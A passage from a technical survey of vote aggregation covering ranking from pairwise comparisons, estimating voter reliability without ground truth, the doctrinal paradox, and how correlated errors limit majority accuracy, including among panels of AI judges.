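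Maximum likelihood and the spectral method are two popular ways to estimate the scores when the pairs are fixed in advance. The spectral method sets up a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, and ranks the options by how much time the walk spends at each. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) shows that the spectral method and maximum likelihood with a small penalty on extreme scores both need the smallest possible number of comparisons, up to a constant factor. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (2020) works out the best constant and shows that maximum likelihood achieves it but the spectral method does not. The two methods had looked equally good in the 2017 paper's experiment because the scores there had an unusually simple two-level structure.

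Choosing each pair in light of the answers so far can save many comparisons, because options that are clearly in or out need no more attention. The newest result of this kind is by Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their algorithm stops when it can name the top k with error probability at most δ. As δ tends to 0, its expected number of comparisons approaches

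ln(1/δ) / Γ,

which exactly matches a lower bound for every method. Γ is the amount of information that the best possible mix of pairs provides, per comparison, against the hardest alternative to rule out, meaning a set of scores with a different top k. In any such alternative, some option outside the true top k has caught up with one inside it. For the top four of 20 there are 64 pairs in which this could happen, and the algorithm keeps learning which are the most vulnerable.

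When there are two options and the better one wins 60% of comparisons, Γ is 0.020 and the formula gives about 149 comparisons for δ = 0.05. If the better one wins 55%, the formula gives about four times as many. An earlier algorithm, SEEKS, came within a factor of log n of a lower bound for n options, under somewhat different assumptions. The new guarantee removes that gap only in the limit of very small δ, so it doesn't show which method is best at an ordinary error rate such as 5%.

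The problem is easier if every comparison has the same fixed probability of being wrong, however close the options are. Finding the k-th best of n options, for k up to n/2, then takes a number of comparisons proportional to n × ln(k/δ). Gu and colleagues list the exact constant as an open problem.

More comparisons don't always help when voters differ in what they value. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, take the ground truth to be the ranking of options by their average value to users. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and a user who values A more than B by L picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10L)). If three-quarters of users value A more by 0.2 and the rest value B more by 0.8, B has the higher average value, but A wins 66% of comparisons. A would also win 66% if every user valued it more by 0.067. If each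 user makes only one comparison, the data from these two populations are statistically identical, so we can't tell which option is better, however many users vote.

Asking the same user about the same pair on the same task several times solves this by revealing how strong the preference is. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions must grow with ln(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two options, and that this rate is enough. Averaging users' maximum likelihood estimates can require a number that grows with 1/Δ², because those estimates are biased. The result assumes that repeated answers are independent given the user's preference, which is doubtful for people who remember their earlier answers.

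## Learning which voters are reliable from the votes alone

The threshold rule for approval votes needs each voter's p and q, but usually nobody has measured them. If the same voters have judged many items, we can estimate their competence from how often they agree, without knowing any of the correct answers.

Take three conditionally independent reviewers with competences p_1, p_2 and p_3. Two reviewers agree on a file when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree with probability p_1 p_2 + (1−p_1)(1−p_2). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

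2 × agreement − 1 = (2p_1 − 1) × (2p_2 − 1).

Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the files, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.64, so p_1 is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for p_2 and 0.6 for p_3. But competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, so anyone using the method also needs some reason to believe that the voters do better than chance.

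### Guess the truth, score the voters, repeat

The standard method for more voters and separate values of p and q comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). For the file reviewers, it works as follows.

1. Guess the truth. As a first estimate of the probability that a file is defective, take the share of reviewers who marked it.
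2. Score the voters against the guess. A reviewer's p is the share of defective files they marked, with each file counted in proportion to its probability of being defective. Their q comes from the clean files in the same way.
3. Reweight. Use these scores and Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability for each file. Marks from reviewers with better scores now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

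Allouche and colleagues adapt the idea to hidden sets. Their version makes a definite guess at each set instead of keeping probabilities, which they think is easier to explain to voters. In each round, the method first finds the most probable set for every list, using the threshold rule and any limits on the set's size. It then sets p_i to voter i's approval rate for items inside the estimated sets, and q_i to voter i's approval rate for items outside them. Finally, it updates each item's prior probability according to how many of the estimated sets contain it.

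Each step sets one group of unknowns to its best values given all the others, so the likelihood never falls. L lists of m items have only 2^(mL) possible combinations of correct sets, so if the priors stay fixed, the procedure eventually stops. If the priors are updated too, they can keep changing slightly after the sets have settled. The procedure may stop at a local optimum, where the sets are the best ones given the scores and the scores are the best ones given the sets, but another combination of the two has a higher likelihood.

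A small example from the paper has three voters, four lists of the same five items, and one or two correct items per list.

| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1, 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 3 |

The voters start with weights of 0.25, 0.38 and 0.75, which gives a threshold of 0.60. On list 1, item 2 scores 1.13, item 4 scores 1.00 and item 3 scores 0.75. All three exceed the threshold, but only two items can be correct, so the first guess is {2, 4}. The first guesses for the other lists are {2, 5}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}.

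These sets contain eight items in total and leave out 12. Voter 1 approved three of the included items and two of the excluded ones, voter 2 approved three included and one excluded, and voter 3 approved seven included and two excluded. The new weights are 1.10, 1.89 and 3.56, so voter 3 now outweighs the other two combined.

The published formula for the priors seems to have two terms swapped. It gives item 1 a prior of 0.09, although the likelihood is highest at 0.40. With that formula, the procedure stops after five rounds and returns {2, 3} for each of the first three lists and {3} for the last. Voter 3 approved all of these items.

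If we instead leave the priors at one half, the procedure stops at the first-round sets. It would also stop at the published final sets if it started there, and those make the votes about 4.4 times as probable as the first-round sets do. The first-round sets are therefore only a local optimum, and the result depends on where the procedure starts.

### The football quiz

Allouche and colleagues tested their procedure on 76 people who looked at 15 photographs of football matches and ticked the teams they could see, from a list of five. Each photograph showed players from one or two teams. Participants earned a point when their answer included every correct team, and ties went to whoever had ticked fewer teams overall. This gave participants a reason not to tick every team, and only two of them ticked them all.

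| Rule | Exact recovery | Item accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating procedure, one or two teams | 60% | 88% |
| Alternating procedure, any number of teams | 53% | 86% |
| Most common ballot | 46% | 84% |
| Majority on each team | 26% | 80% |

With 15 photographs, these exact-recovery rates correspond to nine, eight, seven and four photographs. The limits on the set's size therefore gained the procedure one photograph. The gap between the procedure and the majority is more convincing, especially as the majority rule also used the limits: if no team had a majority it returned the most popular one, and if more than two did it kept the top two. The procedure also did better than both simple rules on random subgroups of 10 to 74 participants. (If the program used the printed formula for the priors, the guarantee about the likelihood doesn't cover these runs.)

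The modal rule, which returns the most common ballot, did much better here than it would for the nine reviewers and their 20 files, partly because there are only five teams. Allouche and colleagues also describe the participants as polarised, with experts who gave similar answers close to the truth and others whose answers were scattered. A minority of experts can therefore make the correct set the most common ballot, even when most people fail to recognise the teams.

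### Ballot size as a sign of reliability

These scoring methods work poorly when there is only one question, because no voter has a track record. The ballot-length method described earlier still applies, because someone who hears a recording and ticks only Arabic and Hebrew probably knows more than someone who also ticks Persian and Turkish.

Allouche and colleagues also ask when small ballots deserve more weight even if all voters are equally reliable. In these models, a ballot is less likely the further it is from the correct answer. A ballot is closer to the correct answer if it contains that answer than if it doesn't, and the best rule gives more weight to small ballots exactly when this difference shrinks as ballots grow.

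If distance is the number of mistakes, a ballot with j options is at distance j − 1 when it contains the answer and j + 1 when it doesn't. The difference is 2 for every j, so a plain count of approvals is best. The Jaccard distance instead divides the number of mistakes by the number of options that are on the ballot or correct. A ballot is at distance 1 − 1/j when it contains the answer and 1 when it doesn't. The difference is 1/j, so a voter who ticks three options gives each of them a third of a vote.

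The Jaccard rule was slightly more accurate than a plain count on each of the earlier sets of questions (animals, textures and languages), mainly when there were few voters. Estimating each voter's competence from the length of their ballot uses only one observation per voter, which may explain why it didn't help on textures.

### Trusting voters who are close to the others

The starting weights in the three-voter example came from another shortcut, which gives more weight to voters whose answers are close to everyone else's. *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2019) bases this on what it calls the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. Good voters give similar answers because they are all near the truth, while each bad voter is wrong in a different way.

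For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, let f_i be voter i's error rate and μ the average error rate. Voter i then disagrees with a randomly chosen other voter with probability

μ + (1 − 2μ) × f_i.

If the other voters' average error rate, μ, is 0.3, a voter with an error rate of 0.1 disagrees with them 34% of the time, and one with an error rate of 0.4 disagrees 46% of the time. We can therefore infer voters' error rates from how often they disagree with the others, provided μ is below one half.

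Meir and colleagues also prove a general version for numerical answers, where f_i is a voter's expected squared error. A voter's expected squared distance to another voter is f_i + μ − 2 × (the voter's bias × the group's average bias). The last term makes a voter who shares the group's bias look more accurate. If a repair takes 40 hours but people estimate 50 on average, someone who says 50 is closer to the others than someone who says 40. Without any assumption about bias, the theory guarantees only that a voter whose expected squared error is more than nine times the average will be further from the others than one whose error is below average.

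The tests measured how much each method closed the performance gap between equal weights and weights based on true competence. On GoldenGate, a set of two-category image labels from 15 workers, the closeness method closed 65% of the gap and Dawid-Skene closed 79%. On forecasts of real events, closeness closed between 2% and 14%. When people judged pictures of dots, it closed less than 2%, and Dawid-Skene did worse than equal weights. Iterating the closeness method, so that closeness to good voters counts for more, usually helped.

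### When a shared mistake looks like skill

All these methods except the one based on ballot size assume that when voters agree, the best explanation is that they are right. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that workers who submit similar answers can raise their own weights. This can happen even when the workers are honest.

Suppose half of a very large number of files are defective, and nine reviewers judge them all. Five work independently, each with competence 0.8. The other four learned the same faulty rule for spotting defects, so their verdicts always match and are right 70% of the time.

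The scoring loop starts with a majority vote and gives each reviewer a single competence score. The five independent reviewers can outvote the four in the block only when all five disagree with the block, so the majority matches the block's verdict on 90% of the files. The block's members therefore score 90%, while the independent reviewers score 72%. These scores give each block member a weight of 2.21 and each independent reviewer a weight of 0.94, so the four outweigh the five on every file. In the next round, the guess is the block's verdict, so the block's members score 100% and the others 62%, and the procedure stops.

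The result is right 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the unweighted majority and 94% for a majority of the five independent reviewers alone. Weighting by closeness also gives the block too much weight, because a block member disagrees with the other reviewers 24% of the time on average, and an independent reviewer 35%.

A better starting point wouldn't reliably fix this. If we assume independence, the most likely explanation for four people who always agree is that they are always right. The block's verdicts then explain the votes better than the truth does, by a factor of about five for every file, so adding files makes the wrong answer look more certain.

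Testing the reviewers on a few files with known answers would expose the problem. The four always agree, as perfect reviewers would, but ten known files have a 97% chance of including at least one that all four get wrong. Several such files would be strong evidence that their errors have a common source. Counting the block as one voter would then raise accuracy to 94%.

Ten files are too few to rank the reviewers by score, since the block would get about seven right and a typical independent reviewer about eight. Even knowing each reviewer's exact accuracy would not fully solve the problem. Weighting the votes correctly for accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8, but still treating all nine reviewers as independent, makes the panel right 91.6% of the time. The known answers are most useful for showing which reviewers make the same mistakes.

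### Modelling dependence between AI judges

These problems are likely to affect AI judges because they often share training data and stylistic preferences. Reweighting the judges did little to help the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which a later section describes. Several recent methods try to model the dependence between judges instead.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the answer's real quality and hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a preference for long answers. The method uses correlations between the judges' scores to separate direct links between particular judges from a few factors that affect many of them. One of these factors should be quality, but the scores alone don't show which. By default, the method picks the factor that explains the most shared variation. This again assumes that quality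 is the strongest shared influence on the scores, so it fails if a common preference for long answers is stronger. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to choose the factor when the default is doubtful.

CARE was tested on 12 datasets, with between 11 and 20 fairly small models as judges, and the results were compared with human labels. On the six datasets with numerical scores, it had the lowest error every time. The headline improvement of 26.8% is relative to a majority vote, and the improvement over a simple average on the same dataset was 9%. On the six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate on five. But the choice of version matters, because on one dataset the better version scored 69.5% and the other scored 54.3%, below the majority vote's 62.6%.

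Dawid-Skene beat the majority vote on three of those six datasets and lost on the other three, two of them by 15 percentage points. Shared errors could explain these losses, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, because people may share some of the judges' preferences.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that dependence between judges can also be informative. For each pair of judges, its model adds a term that makes them more or less likely to approve the same item. If these terms are the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence. If the terms change with the true answer, the best rule must also consider which judges voted together.

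In an extreme example, every judge says yes half the time whatever the truth, so a single vote is uninformative. But the judges tend to agree with one another, on either yes or no, only when the true answer is yes. A rule based only on the size of the majority therefore becomes almost perfect as the panel grows, while any method that assumes independence gets no information from the votes. In a second example, each judge is better than chance, but the panel sometimes agrees on the wrong answer, and a method that assumes independence treats that agreement as strong evidence for it. Both results compare such a method with a rule that is given the pattern of dependence, which in practice someone would have to estimate.

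These models can correct for errors that some judges share, but a bias shared by all the judges is harder to correct. *AGORA* (2026) learns reliability weights from AI judges' scores. Across 100 random panels, it matched human ratings better than other standard methods did. But the paper warns that its results inherit any bias that all the judges share, and it recommends keeping human evaluation where the stakes are high. If every judge overrates long answers to the same degree, their scores look just as they would if long answers really were better, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel.

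## Correct sets whose members are logically connected

The threshold rule decides each item separately, which works when any combination of items could be correct. Often the items are propositions and some of them follow from others. Suppose a court must judge three:

- P: the defendant did a certain thing.
- Q: the defendant had a contractual obligation not to do it.
- R: the defendant is liable for breach of contract.

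By law, R is true exactly when P and Q are both true, so P and Q are the premises and R is the conclusion. The set of true propositions must be {P, Q, R}, {P}, {Q} or the empty set. The other four subsets contradict the law. In an example from List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, each of three judges submits a consistent ballot:

| | P | Q | R |
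|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority verdicts are that the defendant broke an obligation and that the defendant is not liable, which cannot both be true. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986, and it is now called the doctrinal paradox, or the discursive dilemma.

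Replacing majority voting on each proposition with another rule doesn't help much. Dietrich and List (2026) prove an impossibility theorem for three or more issues connected in this way in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. If a rule treats all voters equally, settles each issue using only the votes on that issue, and meets a few further conditions, it will sometimes turn consistent ballots into an inconsistent result.

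The two standard solutions both ignore some of the votes. In premise-based voting, the court takes a majority vote on P and another on Q, then deduces R. In conclusion-based voting, it takes a majority vote on R alone and reaches no collective view on P or Q. With the three ballots above, the defendant is liable under premise-based voting but not under conclusion-based voting.

### Two true premises

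Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) ask in *Democratic answers to complex questions* which procedure is better at finding the truth. In their model, every voter has the same competence p on each premise, errors are independent across voters and premises, and voters deduce R correctly from their own views of P and Q.

Suppose both premises are true and p is 0.7. A voter accepts R only if they get both premises right, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Each voter is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong about R than right, so adding voters makes a majority vote on R less likely to be correct.

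| Voters | Premise vote right about R | Conclusion vote right about R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 9 | 81.2% | 47.5% |
| 101 | above 99.9% | 42.0% |
| 1,001 | above 99.9% | 26.3% |
| 10,001 | above 99.9% | 2.3% |

Whenever R has a majority, P and Q each have one too, so the difference between the two columns is the probability of the paradox. It is 13% for three voters, 34% for nine and 58% for 101.

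List proves that when both premises are true, the probability of the paradox tends to 1 as the number of voters grows if competence is between 0.5 and √0.5 (about 0.707), and tends to 0 if competence is higher. A competence of 0.7 is just below this threshold, which is why the conclusion vote deteriorates so slowly. At 0.6, a voter accepts R only 36% of the time. With 101 such voters, the conclusion vote is right about 0.2% of the time, while the premise vote is right about 96% of the time.

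With k premises, the required competence is the k-th root of one half, or 0.87 for five premises and 0.93 for ten. If R requires only one of two premises to be true, the same results hold with true and false swapped, so a large conclusion vote tends to accept R when both premises are false.

This is compatible with another theorem by Dietrich and List, which implies that inconsistencies disappear in large groups of independent, competent voters. That theorem requires voters to be competent on every proposition, including R, and voters with a competence of 0.7 on each premise are not competent on R.

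List stresses that the result also depends on each voter's errors on P and Q being independent. The conclusion vote depends on whether more than half of voters tend to get both premises right. At a competence of 0.7, a correlation of 0.05 between a voter's errors on P and Q is enough for that, but at 0.6 the correlation would have to be above 0.58. If the errors always coincide, the paradox can't occur, so the two procedures always agree.

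### When a premise is false

Now suppose P is true and Q is false, so the defendant is not liable. A voter with competence 0.7 wrongly accepts R only by being right about P and wrong about Q, which has probability 0.21. A voter who is wrong about both premises still correctly rejects R. The results for nine voters are as follows.

| Premises that are true | Premise vote right about R | Conclusion vote right about R |
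|---|---|---|
| Both | 81.2% | 47.5% |
| One | 91.1% | 97.6% |
| Neither | 99.0% | above 99.9% |

The better procedure overall depends on how often the premises are true. If each is true half the time, independently of the other, the premise vote is right 90.6% of the time and the conclusion vote 85.7%. If each is true only one time in five, the premise vote is right 95.8% of the time and the conclusion vote 97.1%. *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of the paper by Bovens and Rabinowicz, reports the same general pattern, in which the premise vote is usually better but the conclusion vote tends to do better with small committees, weak voters and premises that are seldom true.

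The conclusion vote wins here mainly because it rarely accepts R. If each premise is true one time in five, R is true only 4% of the time, so a court that never found anybody liable would be right 96% of the time. A premise vote can also be made stricter by requiring six votes out of nine for each premise instead of five. The court then judges R correctly 97.5% of the time, and no other rule can do better under these assumptions.

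Lowering the quota also helps the conclusion vote when the quota is too strict. When each premise is true half the time, requiring four votes for R instead of five raises the vote's accuracy from 85.7% to 88.0%. In a very large group, about 49% of voters accept R when it is true and at most 21% when it is false, so any quota between those percentages gives the right answer. The conclusion vote fails in large groups because its quota is one half, but in small groups it would discard useful information even with a better quota.

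Voters who all want the right outcome might make this adjustment themselves. Suppose voters who accept only one premise still vote for R one time in five. Support for R is then 57% when both premises are true, 33% when one is true and 17% when neither is, so the majority in a large group is right in all three cases. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, prove that if voters share a goal and vote strategically, conclusion voting can almost always reach the right decision when the group is large enough.

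For any finite group, premise voting can do at least as well as conclusion voting, because voters can use it to imitate a conclusion vote. Anyone who would have voted for R votes for both premises, and everyone else votes for neither. This result describes what voters could achieve if they coordinated on a good way of voting.

Choosing the right quotas is harder when voters are strategic. *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2014) finds that even voters who want only true verdicts make full use of their information under separate quotas only in some cases. *Bargaining and Judgment Aggregation* (Bozbay, 2012) finds that when the two propositions being voted on constrain each other, a voting rule can make full use of voters' information only in rare situations.

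### Being right for the right reasons

If the defendant did the thing but had no contract, a court could correctly reject liability because it wrongly believed that the defendant had not done it. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore distinguish being right about R from being right about R for the right reasons, which also requires being right about both premises. For a court that issues a verdict on every proposition, being right for the right reasons is the same as exact recovery.

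A conclusion vote counts as right for the right reasons only if a majority of voters are each right about both premises. By this standard, the premise vote always does at least as well as the conclusion vote, because a majority that is right about both premises is also a majority on P and on Q. The premise vote can also succeed when the conclusion vote doesn't, since the majorities that are right about P and Q may consist of different people. With nine voters of competence 0.7, the premise vote is right for the right reasons 81.2% of the time and the conclusion vote 47.5%, whichever premises are true. So in the example where the conclusion vote was right about R 97.1% of the time, more than half of its correct verdicts lacked a majority with the right reasons.

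The philosopher Philip Pettit favours premise voting partly because it makes a group's reasons public, so that people can contest them. Bovens and Rabinowicz answer that on some accounts of knowledge, a reliable method is enough for knowledge, so the conclusion vote is preferable wherever it is more reliable. The choice also depends on whether anyone will use the findings on the premises again. If the same contract is at issue in a later case, a mistake about Q matters even if the verdict on R was correct.

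### The most probable consistent set

One way to choose between the procedures is maximum likelihood, with only the four consistent sets as candidates. The judges deduce R from their views of P and Q, so their votes on R add no information. The likelihood of each set therefore depends only on how many of the six votes on P and Q agree with it. At a competence of 0.7, each extra agreement multiplies the likelihood by 0.7/0.3.

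| Candidate set | Premise votes that agree | Probability, with even priors |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 4 | 49% |
| P | 3 | 21% |
| Q | 3 | 21% |
| none | 2 | 9% |

The maximum likelihood estimate is {P, Q, R}, the same set the premise vote gives. Apart from ties, the two always coincide when voters are equally competent and judge the premises independently. If competence varies, the premise votes must be weighted by the log-odds weights from the jury theorem. In *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, Terzopoulou and Endriss derive such a rule for voters who are more accurate when they judge one premise than when they judge two.

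But the table also gives a 51% probability that the defendant is not liable, spread over three sets. A court that wants the best chance of getting everything right should choose {P, Q, R}, and one that cares only about R should reject liability. Terzopoulou and Endriss state that their rule is the most accurate about the conclusion among all rules. This example contradicts their claim, which they prove only for rules that settle each premise from the votes on that premise.

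For three judges of competence 0.7 and even priors, rejecting liability after two bare majorities raises accuracy on R only slightly, from 80.7% to 80.9%. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, likewise find that premise voting comes very close to the best possible rule for 11 voters and premises that are each true 70% of the time. That rule requires knowing the voters' competence. If it has to be guessed, they find that overestimating it is better than underestimating it, because an overestimate leads to roughly the same decisions as premise voting, while an underestimate can mean ignoring good advice.

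Another approach is to count disagreements with the ballots on all three propositions, including R, and choose the consistent set with the fewest. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) defines the Kemeny rule for judgements this way. On the three judges' ballots, the sets {P, Q, R}, {P} and {Q} tie with four disagreements each.

Hartmann and colleagues place this rule in a family that differs in how much weight the votes on R receive. Premise voting gives them none, and conclusion voting is the limit as their weight grows. Suppose both premises are true and the group is very large. A share p of voters accepts Q and a share p² accepts R, so {P, Q, R} is closer to the ballots than {P} if

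p + p² > (1 − p) + (1 − p²),

which holds when p is above 0.618. Premise voting requires only 0.5, and conclusion voting requires 0.707. Counting the votes on R makes the rule less reliable here because it counts each judge's doubts about a premise twice.

The set with the fewest disagreements need not be the maximum likelihood estimate, even if judges assess R separately. Suppose they judge all three propositions with competence 0.7 and start again whenever their answers are inconsistent, much like voters in the Mallows model. The three tied sets then have different likelihoods, because a judge is less likely to submit a fully correct ballot when the correct set has more consistent sets close to it. The ballots are about 1.9 times as probable if the correct set is {P, Q, R} as if it is {P} or {Q}.

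### Harder constraints and unclear premises

With premises and a conclusion, maximum likelihood is easy to compute because the premises can have any combination of truth values. Ten premises allow 1,024 consistent sets, but ten separate votes find the best one. This shortcut isn't available when the constraints connect the propositions in more complicated ways. If voters judge every proposition independently, even at the risk of contradicting themselves, the task is to find the consistent set S with the largest

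sum over items j in S of (score_j − τ),

using the scores and threshold from the section on approval votes. The best set may now have to include an item below the threshold or leave out one above it.

A computer can check every subset of 20 propositions, but 100 propositions have more than 10^30 subsets. No efficient method is likely to work for all constraints, because finding a Kemeny ranking is a special case and is NP-hard. In that case, the propositions have the form "a is better than b", and the consistent sets are the possible rankings.

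Premise voting avoids this search, but somebody has to choose the premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz consider a conclusion that is true when at least one of A and B is true and at least one of C and D is true. Suppose one voter accepts A and C, another accepts B and D, and a third accepts none of the four. A majority rejects each of the four propositions, so the group rejects the conclusion if it votes on them. But two of the three voters accept "A or B" and two accept "C or D", so the group accepts the conclusion if it votes on those. Maximum likelihood favours voting on the four simple propositions if voters make independent errors on them. If voters judge "A or B" directly from the evidence, the case for voting on it is stronger.

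Sometimes no proposition is more basic than the others. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates are €106,000, 26 million and €2,900 billion, but the product of the first two is only €2,756 billion. If productivity and GDP serve as the premises, GDP stays at €2,900 billion and the number of workers becomes 27.4 million. Any two of the quantities determine the third, so the choice of premises has to depend on which two the experts can estimate best.

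## What shared errors do to a majority

The jury theorem assumes that voters are competent and conditionally independent. Either premise can sound reasonable on its own, but Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that no single reading of the probabilities makes both reasonable.

### Independence or competence

Suppose file 11 is defective, but a comment at the top claims the code below is safe. We can measure a reviewer's reliability over all the files the team might review, or on file 11 alone, with the comment and everything else the reviewers share held fixed.

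Over all files, competence is plausible because misleading comments are rare, but independence is implausible. Dietrich imagines learning that 99 of the first 100 voters chose the wrong answer. The most likely explanation is that the evidence was misleading, so the remaining voter is probably wrong too. If votes were conditionally independent, we could infer nothing about the remaining vote from the 99 errors.

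Independence is plausible on file 11 alone, because once every shared influence is fixed, reviewers who don't see one another's ballots differ only for private reasons, such as how well they slept. But the comment may push each reviewer's chance of being right below one half, and if it does, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

The theorem requires competence and independence to hold together, so we can't defend competence by averaging over many files and independence by fixing one file. Dietrich's point is that nobody can tell when competence holds on a particular question, not that it usually fails. If we know that nearly every reviewer will call a file clean, their competence on it is close to 1 if the file is clean and close to 0 if it is defective, and we can't tell which without already knowing whether the file is clean.

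In the extreme case, voters share all the relevant evidence and interpret it in the same way. They then all cast the same vote, so the majority is exactly as reliable as one voter.

### Panels that are only as good as their evidence

One reply is to give up the claim that a large group is almost certainly right. In a 2004 paper, Dietrich and List contrast jurors who each have independent evidence with jurors who all see the same evidence. Only the first group can satisfy Condorcet's premises. The second can become very good at judging what the evidence supports, but it can't correct errors in the evidence. If a case rests on one witness who is right 90% of the time, a thousand jurors who interpret the testimony perfectly are also right 90% of the time.

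Voters can share errors even when they have separate evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of several doctors who independently test the same patient for a virus. Something unusual about the patient's body could make all the tests unreliable.

Dietrich and Spiekermann turn this into a jury theorem. They assume that, once the shared circumstances are fixed, votes are independent and all voters have the same chance of being right. This chance varies with the circumstances, and is at least as likely to be above one half by any given amount as below it by the same amount. Among odd-sized groups, larger ones are then at least as reliable as smaller ones. But as groups grow, their reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

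For example, suppose reviewers have competence 0.9 on 60% of files, 0.8 on 30%, and 0.2 on the remaining 10%, where something misleads everyone. Their average competence is 0.8. A majority vote of three reviewers is right 86.2% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 89.6% of the time, but no panel gets above 90%.

If reviewers have competence 0.95 on 80% of files and 0.2 on the rest, their average is still 0.8, but the condition on competence fails because no files have competence 0.8 to balance those at 0.2. A majority of three is then right 81.5% of the time and a majority of nine 80.4%, and accuracy falls towards 80% as the panel grows.

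However, a shared influence limits a large group only if it is strong enough to push competence below one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose everyone, including the leader, has competence 0.8. If voters copy 30% of the time, 56% of a large group is still right when the leader is wrong, so the majority is almost certain to be right. If they copy 40% of the time, only 48% is right when the leader is wrong, so the majority repeats the leader's mistakes.

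### The effective number of votes

To measure how much information a correlated panel provides, score each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let r be the correlation between any two voters' scores, given the truth. Each score has variance p(1−p), and each pair of scores has covariance r × p(1−p). Adding up the n variances and the n(n−1) covariances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right votes,

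[p(1−p)/n] × [1 + (n−1)r].

If the votes were independent, this variance would be p(1−p)/n. The number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated votes is therefore

n / (1 + (n−1)r).

The effective number of votes is how many independent votes a panel is worth. If the correlation r between reviewers is 0.1, nine reviewers are worth five independent ones and a hundred are worth 9.2. As the number of reviewers grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no panel with this correlation is worth more than ten independent votes.

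The ceiling exists because r stays the same as the panel grows. Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, showed that the jury theorem survives if the average correlation between voters is small enough, with a limit that tightens for larger juries. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extends the result about very large groups to many other rules, including plurality voting, the Borda count, the Kemeny rule and the averaging of estimates. Pivato requires three things:

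- Each voter's average vote, over the random errors that voter might make, points to the correct answer.
- The average variance of a vote grows more slowly than the number of voters.
- The average covariance between two voters' errors tends to zero as the group grows.

The last condition allows strong correlations if each voter shares them with only a few others. Suppose 1,001 reviewers work in 91 teams of 11, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each team and none between teams. The average correlation over all pairs is only 0.005, and the panel is worth 167 independent votes. Doubling the number of teams would double the number of independent votes. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the same panel would be worth two votes.

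Pivato proves that social networks meet the condition when voters' errors are correlated only with those of their direct contacts and the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. The condition can hold even if a few people have very many contacts. The result also holds if voters discuss the question before the vote, as long as nobody is too influential.

This is a good answer to worries about people who influence their neighbours. It doesn't help with file 11, where every new reviewer reads the same comment, so the average covariance never shrinks.

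### An error that no majority can get below

The effective number of votes describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't say how often the majority is wrong. For that we need a model of how the errors arise. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a one-factor model, which is also common in the analysis of credit risk. For each file, reviewer i has a hidden score

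Z_i = √ρ × W + √(1−ρ) × ε_i.

W is an influence that all reviewers share, and ε_i is specific to reviewer i. All of these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the hidden score Z_i is also standard normal. Any two reviewers' hidden scores have correlation ρ, called the latent correlation. A high score means the file is misleading for that reviewer, who judges it correctly if the score is at most Φ^-1(p). Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ^-1 is the inverse of Φ. Each reviewer is therefore right with probability p.

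Once W is fixed, the votes are independent, and each is right with probability

Φ( (Φ^-1(p) − √ρ × W) / √(1−ρ) ).

In a very large panel, the majority is right if this probability is above one half and wrong if it is below. It is below one half exactly when W is greater than Φ^-1(p)/√ρ. The error of the majority therefore tends to

Φ( −Φ^-1(p) / √ρ ).

For a competence of 0.8, Φ^-1(p) is 0.842. Li and Hai estimated an average latent correlation of about 0.59 between language models from different families. At a correlation of 0.59, 0.842/√0.59 is 1.096, which a standard normal variable exceeds 13.7% of the time.

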